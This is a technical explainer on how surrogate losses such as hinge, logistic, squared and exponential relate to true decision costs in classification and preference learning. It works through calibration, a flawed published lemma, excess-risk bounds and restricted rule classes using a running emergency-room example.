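# Surrogate losses in preference learning: when they change the decision rule

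## True losses, surrogate losses and decision rules

A surrogate loss is a function that a learning algorithm minimises in place of the true loss, which is the loss someone cares about. The true loss might measure the harm of treating the wrong patient or of ranking two answers in the wrong order. It is usually hard to minimise directly, so practitioners minimise a smoother function and hope that it leads to the same decisions. Preference learning, the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from their choices, depends heavily on this substitution. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) describes training language models on human preferences as, at its core, minimising a convex surrogate over pairs of responses. The people whose choices an algorithm learns from may also be optimising something easier than what they care about.

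### The doctor's problem

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) uses the running example of an emergency-room doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor's observation, x, consists of the patient's records and test results. The correct decision, y, is 1 (treat) if the patient is having a heart attack and 0 (do not treat) otherwise. The doctor does not see y, but x gives a posterior probability, q(x), that y is 1. A decision rule is a function from x to a decision. The rule class, usually called the hypothesis class in machine learning, is the set of rules the doctor can use.

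Each of the four combinations of decision and correct decision has a cost, written C with the decision as the first subscript and the correct decision as the second. For example, C10 is the cost of treating someone who is not having a heart attack. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | No heart attack (y = 0) | Heart attack (y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Do not treat | C00 = 0 | C01 = 100 |
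| Treat | C10 = 8 | C11 = 28 |

Four numbers look like four separate judgements about what matters, but for choosing a rule they amount to one. A patient without a heart attack costs at least C00 whatever the doctor does, and a patient with one costs at least C11. No rule can change those amounts, so they cannot favour one rule over another. What a rule does control is the extra cost of mistakes. A false positive, meaning unnecessary treatment, adds C10 − C00 = 8. A false negative, meaning a missed heart attack, adds C01 − C11 = 72. Scale the two so that they sum to 1, and the false positive costs

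c = (C10 − C00) / (C10 + C01 − C00 − C11) = 8/80 = 0.1,

which leaves 0.9 for the false negative. Laidlaw and Russell prove the general statement: the expected cost of any rule under the original table equals a constant a times its expected cost under the scaled one, plus a constant b. Here a is 80, the denominator of c, and b is the unavoidable part. Since a is positive, both tables put all rules in the same order.

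The reduction requires a correct decision to have a lower loss than the corresponding mistake, as Laidlaw and Russell assume (C00 < C10 and C11 < C01). This puts c strictly between 0 and 1. If treatment harmed heart-attack patients more than leaving them untreated, the second inequality would fail, and with these figures for healthy patients the best rule would be never to treat anyone. Computing c from the losses of the two errors alone would wrongly give 8/108, or about 0.074, because it ignores the loss of 28 from a treated heart attack.

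The best rule now follows from comparing two expected costs for a single patient. Treating costs c(1 − q(x)) on average, because the doctor pays c only if there is no heart attack. Not treating costs (1 − c)q(x). Treating is at least as cheap when c(1 − q(x)) ≤ (1 − c)q(x), and the product cq(x) cancels from both sides to leave

treat when q(x) ≥ c.

When q(x) = c, the two options have the same expected cost, so an optimal rule may choose either. The threshold rule is the two-option case of a principle that Elkan (2001) states for any number of classes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*: the optimal prediction is the class with the lowest expected cost, given the class probabilities. In the original units, the expected cost for a patient with q(x) = 0.08 is 8 + 20 × 0.08 = 9.6 with treatment and 100 × 0.08 = 8 without it. The doctor should therefore not treat this patient, but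 the mistaken threshold of 0.074 would lead to treatment.

### Risk, excess risk and a doctor with less to go on

The risk of a rule is its expected loss over the whole population. Suppose that of every 100 patients, 60 have clear tests and q(x) = 0.02, 30 have an ambiguous electrocardiogram and q(x) = 0.2, and 10 have an alarming one and q(x) = 0.7. With c = 0.1, the best rule treats the last two groups. Its risk is 7.0 per patient in the units of the table, or 0.038 on the scaled loss. A rule that treats only the last group has a risk of 9.4, or 0.068 scaled. The second rule's excess risk, the amount by which its risk exceeds the lowest attainable, is therefore 2.4, or 0.030 scaled.

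A doctor could end up with that worse rule without any error of judgement. Laidlaw and Russell suggest modelling a doctor under pressure as someone who can use only blood pressure and heart rate. Suppose the clear and ambiguous patients look alike on those two readings. Together, these 90 patients have 7.2 heart attacks on average, a pooled probability of 0.08, which is below the threshold. The doctor's best option is then to treat none of them, so the ambiguous patients, among whom six heart attacks are expected, go untreated.

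Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, splits excess risk into estimation error and approximation error. Estimation error is the gap between the chosen rule and the best rule in the class, and approximation error is the gap between that best rule and the best rule of any kind. For the doctor with two readings, the estimation error is zero, so the whole 0.030 is approximation error. Removing it would require a richer class rather than a different loss.

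### Why learners avoid the true loss

Someone who knows q(x) and can use any rule only needs to compare q(x) with c. A learning algorithm has to choose a rule from a restricted class using a finite set of examples. The rules typically have the form "decide 1 when f(x) ≥ 0", where f is a score function with adjustable weights. The true loss depends only on the sign of the score, so it stays the same when the score moves from −5 to −0.01 but changes when the score moves from −0.01 to 0.01. Because the slope of the loss is zero almost everywhere, a method that relies on the slope can't determine how to improve the weights.

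Methods that don't follow slopes also have trouble minimising the number of mistakes. For many rule classes, finding the rule with the fewest mistakes on a set of examples is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm guaranteed to work on every instance would yield fast algorithms for a huge range of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The standard case is the halfspace, a rule that compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Early proofs showed only that near-perfect approximation is NP-hard, such as getting within a factor of 261/262 of the best agreement with the examples. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) proved a much stronger result in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*. Even when a conjunction of yes/no features ("chest pain and abnormal tracing") labels 99 per cent of the examples correctly, finding a halfspace that labels 51 per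 cent of them correctly is NP-hard. One of the two constant rules, always answering 0 or always answering 1, already labels at least 50 per cent correctly.

The hardness result concerns the worst case, and Feldman and colleagues point out that halfspaces are efficiently learnable when label errors are random. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) notes that the NP-hardness proofs known at that time covered only algorithms that must output a halfspace. For algorithms that can output other kinds of rules, the evidence of hardness rested on cryptographic and average-case assumptions.

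### The common surrogates

Surrogates get round the difficulty by charging for the size of the score as well as its sign. Code the correct decision as +1 or −1 and multiply it by the score to get the margin, t, which is positive when the decision is right and large when it is right with room to spare. With equal costs for the two errors, the true loss is 1 for negative t and 0 for positive t. Four surrogates recur in the literature, here with their values at a few margins:

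| Loss | Formula | t = −2 | t = −0.5 | t = 0.5 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True loss (equal costs) | 1 if the sign is wrong | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − t) | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Logistic | log₂(1 + e^(−t)) | 3.07 | 1.41 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Exponential | e^(−t) | 7.39 | 1.65 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Squared | (1 − t)² | 9 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 4 |

All four are convex: a straight line between two points on the curve never passes below it. If the score is a weighted sum of features, the total loss is then convex in the weights as well, and any local minimum is a global one. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, credit convexity with making methods such as the support vector machine computationally efficient, and they add that the surrogate has statistical consequences to set against that advantage. (With a neural network the loss is no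 longer convex in the weights, though it still has a usable slope.)

In the last column, the squared loss is 4 for a decision that is correct by a wide margin, which is higher than its value for a narrowly wrong decision. Zhong's "quadratic" loss avoids this by being zero when t is above 1, so results about it do not automatically carry over to the plain squared loss.

If one kind of error is worse than the other, the surrogate loss gives it more weight. For any of these surrogates Φ, the weighted loss is cΦ(−f(x)) when the correct decision is 0 and (1 − c)Φ(f(x)) when it is 1. For the doctor with c = 0.1, a heart-attack patient with a wrong score counts nine times as much as a healthy patient whose score is wrong by the same amount.

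Every surrogate in the table lies on or above the true loss. This is a weak reason to think that minimising one is safe, though it is sometimes given as the reason. An upper bound is useful when the surrogate can be driven close to zero, which is impossible under uncertainty. Of the patients with q(x) = 0.2, some will have heart attacks and some will not, so whatever score the learner gives them will be wrong for one group or the other.

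### Learning from decisions and learning from comparisons

These losses arise in two preference learning settings. One is inverse decision theory, where an observer tries to infer the doctor's c from which patients the doctor treats. The observer doesn't know the loss, and surrogates matter because the doctor, like an algorithm, may have been minimising one.

In the other setting, a person compares two items, such as two answers to the same question, and indicates which is better. The learner fits a score function h so that preferred items score higher. Mohri and Zhong set w = 1 if the person prefers the first item and w = −1 otherwise, and write Δh for the first item's score minus the second's. The true loss is the misranking loss, which is 1 when the sign of Δh disagrees with w and 0 when it agrees. Mohri and Zhong treat a tie as a prediction that the person prefers the first item, so a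 model that gives everything the same score misranks every pair in which the person preferred the second. The surrogate is Φ(w·Δh), which uses the difference of scores in place of the single score in the doctor's problem. Developers train reward models, which score a language model's answers, by minimising a surrogate of this form. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises a logistic surrogate of the same form without a separate reward model.

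Misranking loss takes no view on how people come to prefer one thing to another. The Bradley–Terry model does. It assumes that the log-odds of preferring one item to another equal the difference of their scores, so that

P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δh)).

If three items have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the model predicts that people will choose the first over the second 73 per cent of the time, and the first over the third 88 per cent. Dividing every score by ten doesn't change the ranking, and so doesn't change the misranking loss, but it lowers the 73 per cent to 52. Adding the same number to all three scores changes neither the ranking nor the predicted percentages.

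Under this model, the negative log-probability of an observed comparison is ln(1 + e^(−w·Δh)), which is the logistic surrogate up to the base of the logarithm. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores by maximum likelihood is therefore the same computation as minimising the logistic surrogate on comparisons. Someone can use the logistic surrogate without assuming the model is true, but then they have no particular reason to trust the 73 per cent figure.

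### Three versions of the question

"Does the surrogate change the rule?" is ambiguous, and a surrogate can pass on one reading and fail on another.

The most lenient test of a surrogate assumes that the learner can choose any score function and reaches the minimum of the surrogate risk. The surrogate is called calibrated if the sign of the resulting score always gives the best decision under the true loss. Because the learner can set the score at each observation independently, calibration can be checked one observation at a time.

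In practice, training stops above the minimum, so it also matters whether a rule that nearly minimises the surrogate risk is nearly optimal under the true loss. Take the doctor's ambiguous patients, with q(x) = 0.2 and c = 0.1. For each of them, the expected weighted logistic loss is lowest, at 0.232, when the score is about 0.81, and the doctor correctly treats because the score is positive. A score just below zero has an expected loss of 0.260 and leaves the patient untreated. If the ambiguous patients all receive such a score and the other patients' scores are at their best values, the surrogate risk for the whole population is less than 0.009 above its minimum, yet the excess risk under the true loss is the full 0.030. A useful bound would give a ceiling on the true excess risk for any surrogate excess risk, and that ceiling would go to zero as the surrogate excess does. Bartlett and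 colleagues derived a general relationship of this kind for nonnegative surrogates.

Both of those readings let the learner pick any score function. In a restricted class, the scores are tied together, because changing one weight moves the scores of many patients at once. Minimising the surrogate may then give some patients scores with the wrong sign in exchange for better-sized scores for others, which does not reduce the true loss. The result may not be the best rule in the class. *Learning Halfspaces and Neural Networks with Random Initialization* (2015) says that the halfspaces produced by convex surrogates "are not necessarily optimal". Zhong argues that guarantees proved for the set of all functions are not relevant to a learner confined to a smaller class H. The replacement is an H-consistency bound, which limits the true excess risk in terms of the surrogate excess risk for that class,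 with both measured from the best that H allows.

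## Does the surrogate give the right answer for a single decision?

If a learner can choose any score function, we only need to check that the best score for each observation has the right sign. It does for the common surrogates, as long as the costs enter the loss in the right place. The proof is short, but one published version relies on a condition that is slightly too weak.

That version comes from Laidlaw and Russell. They write the surrogate as V, where V(w) is the same thing as Φ(−w) in the notation used so far, so V rises with the score. With the cost weights included, the expected surrogate loss of a score w at posterior probability q is

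L(w) = (1 − q)cV(w) + q(1 − c)V(−w).

If V has a slope V′(0) at zero, the slope of L at zero is

(1 − q)cV′(0) − q(1 − c)V′(0) = V′(0)(c − q),

because the two terms in cq cancel. V′(0) is positive for all four surrogates in the earlier table. When q is above c, therefore, L slopes downwards at zero and a slightly positive score beats a score of zero. No negative score can compete, since a convex curve never drops below its tangent and this tangent climbs as w moves to the left. The minimum lies at a positive score and the learner decides 1, which is the right decision. When q is below c, the same argument in mirror image puts the minimum at a negative score. When q equals c, zero is a minimiser, and either decision is optimal.

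Apart from convexity, the argument uses only the slope of V at zero. This is why surrogates that look so different on a graph agree about the decision. (Sometimes there is no minimum to find. If q = 1, the exponential loss keeps falling as the score grows, but the scores that bring it close to its lower limit are all positive, so the decision is still right.)

### A kink at zero

Laidlaw and Russell state in Lemma F.1 of their appendix that if V is convex and strictly increasing in a neighbourhood of 0, then deciding 1 whenever the best score is at least 0 is optimal under the true loss. They do not require V to be differentiable at 0, and without that condition the conclusion can fail.

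Take V(w) = max(0, 1 + w, 1 + 10w). This function is convex and strictly increasing for w > −1, with a slope of 1 just below zero and 10 just above. Let c = 0.5 and q = 0.2, so that the right decision is 0. The expected loss is 0.4V(w) + 0.1V(−w), which equals 0.5 at w = 0. Moving to w = 0.1 raises it to 0.89. Moving to w = −0.1 lowers the first term by 0.04 but raises the second by 0.1, for a total of 0.56. The minimiser is therefore w = 0, where the rule for ties gives decision 1. The expected true cost is then 0.4, instead of the 0.1 that decision 0 would give.

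Laidlaw and Russell's proof contains an error. They consider an observation with q > c, where V(−w) carries more weight than V(w), and infer that L must be strictly decreasing around zero. That follows only if V is equally steep on both sides of zero. If V has a kink there, increasing w raises V(w) along the steep side and lowers V(−w) along the shallow side, and the difference in steepness can outweigh the difference in weight. The conclusion still holds in this case, because a score of zero leads to decision 1, which is correct when q > c. It can fail when q < c, because a score of zero still leads to decision 1, which is then wrong. They omit that case "without loss of generality", which is unjustified because the rule for ties treats the two cases differently.

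Changing the rule for ties doesn't help. With c = 0.5, this surrogate gives a score of zero to every observation whose posterior probability lies between 1/11 and 10/11. Deciding 1 on ties gets the lower part of that range wrong, and deciding 0 gets the upper part wrong. For the emergency-room doctor with c = 0.1, the range runs from about 0.01 to 0.53, which includes both the clear patients (q = 0.02) and the ambiguous ones (q = 0.2). If ties are decided as 1, the doctor treats everybody, for an excess risk of 0.048 on the scaled loss. If they are decided as 0, the doctor treats neither group, which is wrong for the ambiguous patients and gives an excess of 0.030. In practice, an optimisation algorithm would probably stop slightly above or below zero, and the decision would then depend on rounding.

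Bartlett and colleagues prove that, with equal costs, a convex surrogate is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there. A convex surrogate with a kink at zero is therefore never calibrated, even if it is strictly convex. Their example is a loss equal to e^(−2t) for margins t ≤ 0 and e^(−t) for t > 0, which is strictly convex and decreasing but gives a score of zero to every observation with a posterior probability between 1/3 and 2/3. Kinks elsewhere do not prevent calibration. The hinge loss has its kink at a margin of 1 and is calibrated because it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope. The loss max(0, −t) has its kink at zero, and it is smallest at a score of zero for every posterior strictly between 0 and 1.

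The result is older than the lemma. Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, studied how closely a classifier that minimises a convex upper bound on the error can approach the lowest possible error rate, and Bartlett and colleagues simplified and extended that analysis. Rosasco, De Vito and colleagues (2004), in *Are loss functions all the same?*, derived a general result on the minimiser of the expected risk for convex losses, and Laidlaw and Russell adapted their proof from it. Laidlaw and Russell's three example surrogates (hinge, squared and logistic) are all differentiable at zero, so the repair does not affect those applications. It does matter for the human decision maker they have in mind, because nobody has written down the surrogate that a doctor, for example, uses, and we have to assume that it is differentiable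 at zero.

### Costs in the loss or costs in the threshold

The derivation put c inside the surrogate. Practitioners often train on the surrogate without c and account for the costs afterwards. This works for some surrogates but cannot work for the hinge.

Suppose c = 0.3 and a case has q = 0.4. Deciding 1 has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and deciding 0 has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so 1 is the right decision. The expected weighted surrogate loss is 0.28Φ(w) + 0.18Φ(−w). Its minimiser is ln(0.28/0.18) = 0.44 for the logistic loss, half of that for the exponential loss, and (0.28 − 0.18)/(0.28 + 0.18) = 0.22 for the squared loss. The hinge loss is piecewise linear, so its minimum falls at a corner, here at 1. If the learner leaves out the factors 0.3 and 0.7, the weights on Φ(w) and Φ(−w) become 0.4 and 0.6.

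| Surrogate | Best score, costs in the loss | Best score, costs left out | Threshold that restores the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.44 | −0.41 | −0.85 |
| Hinge | 1 | −1 | none |
| Squared | 0.22 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Exponential | 0.22 | −0.20 | −0.42 |

Every surrogate leads to decision 1 if the costs are included and to decision 0 if they are left out. Decision 0 adds 0.10 to the cost per case. The minimisation still works correctly, because the plain surrogates are calibrated for equal costs, and decision 0 is the right one for a case with q = 0.4 when costs are equal.

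For the logistic loss, the best unweighted score is ln(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds of the posterior probability. This score increases with q, so q is at least 0.3 exactly when the score is at least ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85. Moving the threshold from 0 to −0.85 restores the right rule, and a score of −0.41 now leads to decision 1. Weighting the loss instead gives an unrestricted learner the same rule, because the best weighted score is the best unweighted score minus ln(c/(1 − c)). For the squared and exponential losses, the thresholds are 2c − 1 and half of ln(c/(1 − c)), respectively.

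With the hinge loss, changing the threshold after training cannot move the cutoff from one half to another posterior strictly between 0 and 1. The best unweighted score is −1 for every posterior strictly between 0 and one half, so a case with q = 0.4 gets the same score as a case with q = 0.01. A threshold above −1 and no higher than 1 leaves the cutoff at one half. Any lower threshold gives decision 1 to both of those cases, and any higher one gives decision 0 even to a case with q = 0.99. Anyone who uses the hinge loss therefore has to decide the costs before training.

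Zhang points out that minimising a convex surrogate generally amounts to estimating the probability of each class. The estimate is easy to recover from three of the four scores. If s is the best unweighted score, q is 1/(1 + e^(−s)) for the logistic loss, (1 + s)/2 for the squared loss and 1/(1 + e^(−2s)) for the exponential loss. The hinge score only indicates whether q is above or below one half.

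Keeping the costs out of the loss makes them easier to change. A hospital that revises c from 0.3 to 0.1 only has to move its logistic threshold from −0.85 to −2.20. But the scores must then be accurate around −2.20, where an error in the estimated probability may never have affected a decision before. If a team weights the logistic loss for c = 0.3 and then lowers the threshold to −0.85, unaware that the loss already includes the costs, it counts them twice, and its rule decides 1 for every case with q above 0.155.

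### The cost parameter hidden in an asymmetric loss

Weighting can treat the two errors differently. Some methods also require a wider margin for one class than for the other, and it is not obvious which misclassification costs such a loss corresponds to. Scott (2010), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs*, extended calibration theory to these losses.

The starting point is an equivalence, which *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) later uses to turn known surrogates for equal costs into surrogates for unequal ones: a loss is calibrated for equal costs if and only if its c-weighted version is calibrated for cost parameter c. The proof rescales the weights. In the example above they were 0.28 and 0.18. Divide both by their sum and they become 0.61 and 0.39, so the weighted problem at q = 0.4 has the same minimiser as an unweighted problem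 at a posterior probability of 0.61. In general, this effective posterior is

(1 − c)q / ((1 − c)q + c(1 − q)),

and it passes one half exactly where q passes c. Whatever holds for equal costs at one half carries over to unequal costs at c.

Scott also lets the loss for one class have a different shape from the loss for the other. If both are convex and differentiable at zero, the loss has to fall with the score when the correct decision is 1 and rise with it when the correct decision is 0, and calibration for c then depends on the ratio of the two slopes. Write s₁ for the steepness of the first at zero and s₀ for the steepness of the second. The loss is calibrated for one cost parameter only:

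c = s₀ / (s₀ + s₁).

This is a convenient test, because anyone with the formula for a loss can work out the costs it implies without running anything.

The test detects a mistake that looks like a harmless adjustment. Suppose that both errors are equally costly, and that someone uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − t) when the correct decision is 1 but max(0, 1 + 2t) when it is 0, where t is now the score itself. The steepnesses are 1 and 2, so the loss is calibrated for c = 2/3. At q = 0.6 the best score is −0.5, and the learner decides 0 although 1 is more likely to be correct. Scott's remedy is to divide the second loss by the same factor that multiplies the score inside it. The steepnesses are then equal, the best score at q = 0.6 moves to 1, and one can tune the factor without changing the costs. This is useful because uneven margins improved performance in several studies Scott mentions,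 on data with unequal costs or with many more examples of one class than of the other.

Unbalanced data commonly lead people to set misclassification costs by accident, because a standard remedy is to give the rarer class more weight, often until the two classes count equally. Scott repeats an earlier warning that a weight chosen because it performs well on such data need not be the cost that matters. In the doctor's population, 14.2 per cent of patients have heart attacks, so weights that balance the two classes would put the cut at q = 0.142, however the doctor weighs missed heart attacks against unnecessary treatment. The decisions are still correct in this population because no patient has a posterior probability between 0.1 and 0.142.

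The slope test depends on convexity. Scott works through the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^t), a smooth S-shaped curve, with the score doubled for one class and that class's loss halved to compensate. The slopes at zero balance, as equal costs require, but the loss is calibrated for a cost parameter of about 0.376. At a posterior probability of 0.45, its expected value is lowest when the score grows without limit, so the learner would decide 1 when 0 is right. The slope at zero describes the loss only near zero, and without convexity the lowest point may be somewhere else entirely. Some non-convex surrogates still work. The ordinary sigmoid, with no doubling, is calibrated for equal costs, and the uneven one can be reweighted to fit any c.

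### From surrogate excess to true excess

Calibration applies to a learner that fully minimizes the surrogate loss. For a learner that only gets close to the minimum, Bartlett and colleagues give an upper bound on the excess error, using a construction that can be worked through by hand.

Suppose each of the two errors has a loss of 1, and take one observation with posterior probability q. A wrong decision raises the probability of an error by m = |2q − 1|. For a convex calibrated surrogate Φ, the expected surrogate loss of a wrong decision is lowest when the score is at or just past zero, so it exceeds the minimum at q by at least Φ(0) minus that minimum. Bartlett and colleagues write this lower bound as a function of m, ψ(m). It equals m for the hinge loss, m² for the squared loss, and 1 − √(1 − m²) for the exponential loss.

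To go from one observation to a population, average over the observations. Because ψ is convex, the average of ψ over all the mistakes is at least ψ of their average, which gives

ψ(true excess risk) ≤ surrogate excess risk.

Turning this round gives a ceiling on the true excess for any surrogate excess:

| Unweighted surrogate | Ceiling when surrogate excess is 0.04 | Ceiling when it is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
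| Hinge | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Squared | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Logistic (base 2) | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Exponential | 0.28 | 0.14 |

So a learner within 0.04 of the lowest hinge risk makes at most 4 more errors per 100 decisions than the best possible rule, while a learner within 0.04 of the lowest exponential risk could make 28 more. An example shows that the larger figure can be reached. Suppose that every observation has q = 0.64 and every score is just below zero. The learner always decides 0 when the best decision is 1, so its error rate is 64 per cent instead of 36. Its expected exponential loss is about 1, only about 0.04 above the minimum of 2√(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.96. Bartlett and colleagues show that examples this close to the bound exist for every nonnegative surrogate and every possible excess error rate.

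The sevenfold difference between the hinge and exponential losses in the table doesn't measure how much better the hinge is, because the surrogates have different units. Multiplying the exponential loss by seven changes no decision, but it turns an excess of 0.04 into 0.28. How small an excess a learner can reach with a given amount of data also varies between surrogates. Rosasco and colleagues take this into account and still favour the hinge loss. They find that its convergence rate is much better than that of the squared loss and practically the same as that of the logistic, and that turning hinge scores into decisions does not loosen the bound if the rule class is rich enough. However, Bartlett and colleagues find that strictly convex surrogates, which the hinge is not, can converge faster when few observations are close calls. These results all compare upper bounds, so they don't settle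 which loss will do better on a particular problem.

The last column of the table shows a firmer difference. Cutting the surrogate excess to a quarter also cuts the hinge ceiling to a quarter, but only roughly halves the other three. Zhong proves that all smooth margin-based surrogates have this square-root behaviour near zero, so a different smooth loss may change the constant but will not remove the square root.

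The bound is tighter when the population has no close calls. The worst case above needs posteriors such as 0.64, where a wrong decision adds little surrogate excess. If every observation has q below 0.25 or above 0.75, then m is at least 0.5. Under the squared loss, a wrong decision then adds a surrogate excess of at least m², which is at least half of m, so the true excess is at most twice the surrogate excess. For a surrogate excess of 0.04, the ceiling on the true excess drops from 0.20 to 0.08. For the exponential loss, the same reasoning lowers the ceiling from 0.28 to about 0.15. Bartlett and colleagues prove a general version in which close calls only have to be rare, and the learner benefits without knowing how rare they are.

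Scott extends the ceilings to unequal costs. For the c-weighted hinge loss, the true excess risk on the scaled loss is at most the surrogate excess risk, as it is with equal costs. A learner using the weighted logistic loss could leave the doctor's ambiguous patients untreated even with a surrogate risk less than 0.009 above the minimum. With the weighted hinge loss, the same mistake puts the surrogate risk at least 0.030 above the minimum, because the mistake's true excess risk is 0.030.

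All the upper bounds depend on the surrogate excess, which nobody observes directly. We can measure the surrogate risk during training, but how much of it is unavoidable depends on the posterior probabilities. For example, an average exponential loss of 0.96 is the minimum possible if every observation has q = 0.64, but is far above the minimum of 0.28 if every observation has q = 0.98.

### How a misplaced cost shows in data

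The best rule switches its decision from 0 to 1 where q passes c, and Laidlaw and Russell use this to estimate c from observed decisions. The same plot of decisions against posterior probabilities can also check a learner whose intended c is known. If c should be 0.3 but the switch comes at 0.5, someone most likely left out the costs. A switch near 0.155 suggests that someone counted them twice.

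However, the point at which decisions switch doesn't prove the cause. With c = 0.5 and ties going to 1, the kinked surrogate from earlier produces a clean switch at 1/11, and so does a sound surrogate with c = 1/11. Both give identical decisions in every case, so someone trying to infer a person's priorities couldn't tell the two surrogates apart from any number of decisions.

Someone without good estimates of q can instead check the outcomes of cases whose scores fall close to the threshold. The share that turned out to need decision 1 should be close to c, and a share near one half again suggests that the costs were left out. This check requires that the correct decision eventually becomes known, whichever way the learner decided. It also requires scores that vary smoothly with q, which the hinge loss does not aim for, since its best scores jump from −1 to 1 and leave no cases near the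 threshold.

Neither check can detect a mistake that doesn't change a decision for anyone in the population. The doctor's patients have posteriors of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.7, so any cut above 0.02 and up to 0.2 gives the same decisions as the correct cut at 0.1. A loss built for c = 0.15 would pass both checks until the population included patients with q = 0.12.

Accuracy, the most familiar check, is misleading here because it rises as the decisions get worse. If the doctor's learner leaves out the costs, the treatment threshold moves from 0.1 to 0.5 and the 30 ambiguous patients in every 100 go untreated. Six of them have heart attacks, but the other 24 avoid unnecessary treatment, so total errors fall from 28.2 per 100 patients to 10.2. Accuracy rises from about 72 to 90 per cent, but the average cost per patient also rises, from 7.0 to 9.4.

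## What happens when the learner can choose only some rules

When the learner can choose only some rules, it may have to get one observation wrong to get another right. The true loss and the surrogate weight those mistakes differently, so even with a calibrated surrogate, the rule that minimises the surrogate can differ from the one that minimises the true loss.

### Three observations on a line

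Suppose that x takes only three values and that both errors cost 1.

| x | Probability | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |

In this example, x determines the correct decision. The learner uses a linear score f(x) = wx + b and decides 1 when f(x) ≥ 0. Its decision can switch at most once as x increases, but the correct decision switches twice, so every linear rule gets at least one observation wrong. The lowest possible error probability is 0.2, which the score 4x − 1 achieves by getting only x = −10 wrong.

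The hinge risk of a linear score is

0.4 max(0, 1 + b) + 0.4 max(0, 1 − 0.5w − b) + 0.2 max(0, 1 + 10w − b).

At w = 0 and b = 1, the first term is 0.8 and the second and third are zero. The score is then always 1, so the learner always decides 1 and is wrong with probability 0.4, twice the lowest possible error rate.

To check that no linear score has a lower hinge risk, note that max(0, z) is at least z, and also at least any fraction of z. Keep all of z in the first term, 20/21 of it in the second and 2/21 of it in the third. The hinge risk is then at least

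[42(1 + b) + 40(1 − 0.5w − b) + 2(1 + 10w − b)] / 105 = 84/105 = 0.8,

because everything involving w or b cancels. The bound is exact only if the second and third brackets are both zero, which forces w = 0 and b = 1, so the constant 1 is the only minimiser.

The best rule does badly under the hinge loss because it is so wrong at x = −10. The score 4x − 1 has no hinge loss at the other two observations, but its value at −10 is −41. Its hinge loss there is 42, which adds 8.4 to the risk after multiplying by the probability of 0.2. Smaller weights reduce this loss, but any linear score that gets both x = 0 and x = 0.5 right still has a hinge risk above 1, which is the risk of giving every observation a score of zero.

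The logistic loss does even worse on the same data. Its best linear score is about 0.12 − 0.28x, which is 2.9 at x = −10, 0.12 at x = 0 and −0.02 at x = 0.5. The resulting rule is the exact opposite of the best one. It gets both common observations wrong and errs with probability 0.8.

When a decision maker can choose only certain rules, a surrogate can change the chosen rule even if nothing is uncertain, as it does in the three-point example. Laidlaw and Russell claim that a surrogate makes no difference without uncertainty, even under such a restriction, because the decision maker incurs zero loss. That is true only if one of the available rules is always right, and in the three-point example none is.

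### How large the damage can be

*Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) shows that every convex surrogate, not just the hinge or logistic loss, can fail almost completely with linear scores. The construction puts most cases very close to zero and a few far away on the wrong side. For example, 45 per cent of cases might lie at 0.05 with correct decision 1, 45 per cent at −0.05 with correct decision 0, 5 per cent at −1 with correct decision 1, and 5 per cent at 1 with correct decision 0. Deciding 1 to the right of zero errs on 10 per cent of cases. The score −x minimises the hinge risk, at 0.945, but errs on 90 per cent. Reducing the share of distant cases and moving the rest closer to zero can bring this error rate as near to 100 per cent as one likes, while the best linear rule becomes almost perfect.

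Better guarantees are possible if a linear rule gets most cases right by a clear margin. Suppose some linear score stays between −B and B and has a margin of at least 1 on all but a share ν of cases. Its hinge loss is zero on the cases with that margin and at most B + 1 on the others, so its hinge risk is at most (B + 1)ν. The hinge minimiser's hinge risk can't be higher, and its error rate can't exceed its hinge risk because the hinge lies above the true loss. It therefore errs on at most (B + 1)ν of cases. This bound is useful when the hinge risk can get close to zero. In the three-point example, however, 4x − 1 has B = 41 and ν = 0.2, so the bound is 8.4, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

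Ben-David and colleagues prove that no convex surrogate can guarantee an error rate below half of (B + 1)ν, with this lower bound capped at one half. The hinge loss's worst-case guarantee is therefore within a factor of two of the best possible. Other surrogates can be much worse when B is large, because they penalise distant mistakes more steeply. For example, if B = 200 and ν = 0.0001, meaning that the good score lacks the margin on one case in 10,000, the hinge minimiser errs on at most 2.01 per cent of cases. The paper's lower bounds imply that the error rate can reach 3.1 per cent for the squared hinge and 12.5 per cent for the exponential loss. The logistic loss behaves like the hinge for large B.

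These are worst cases over all possible data, so they don't predict what will happen on an ordinary dataset. But they do show what to look for: a few observations with extreme features that the best rule gets wrong.

### Ignoring features does no harm by itself

Some restrictions leave the surrogate's answer correct. For example, it stays correct for the doctor who can use only blood pressure and heart rate, as long as any function of those two readings is allowed. All patients with the same readings get the same score, but the score for one pair of readings doesn't constrain the score for another, so minimizing the surrogate risk splits into separate problems, one for each pair.

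Within each problem, only the average posterior probability matters. If S is the set of features the doctor uses, the expected surrogate loss at a given value of those features depends on

q_S(x) = P(y = 1 | the features in S).

Calibration applies to q_S as it did to q, so the surrogate leads to decision 1 when q_S is above c and decision 0 when it is below. Laidlaw and Russell show that, under the true loss, the best rule based on those features has the same threshold.

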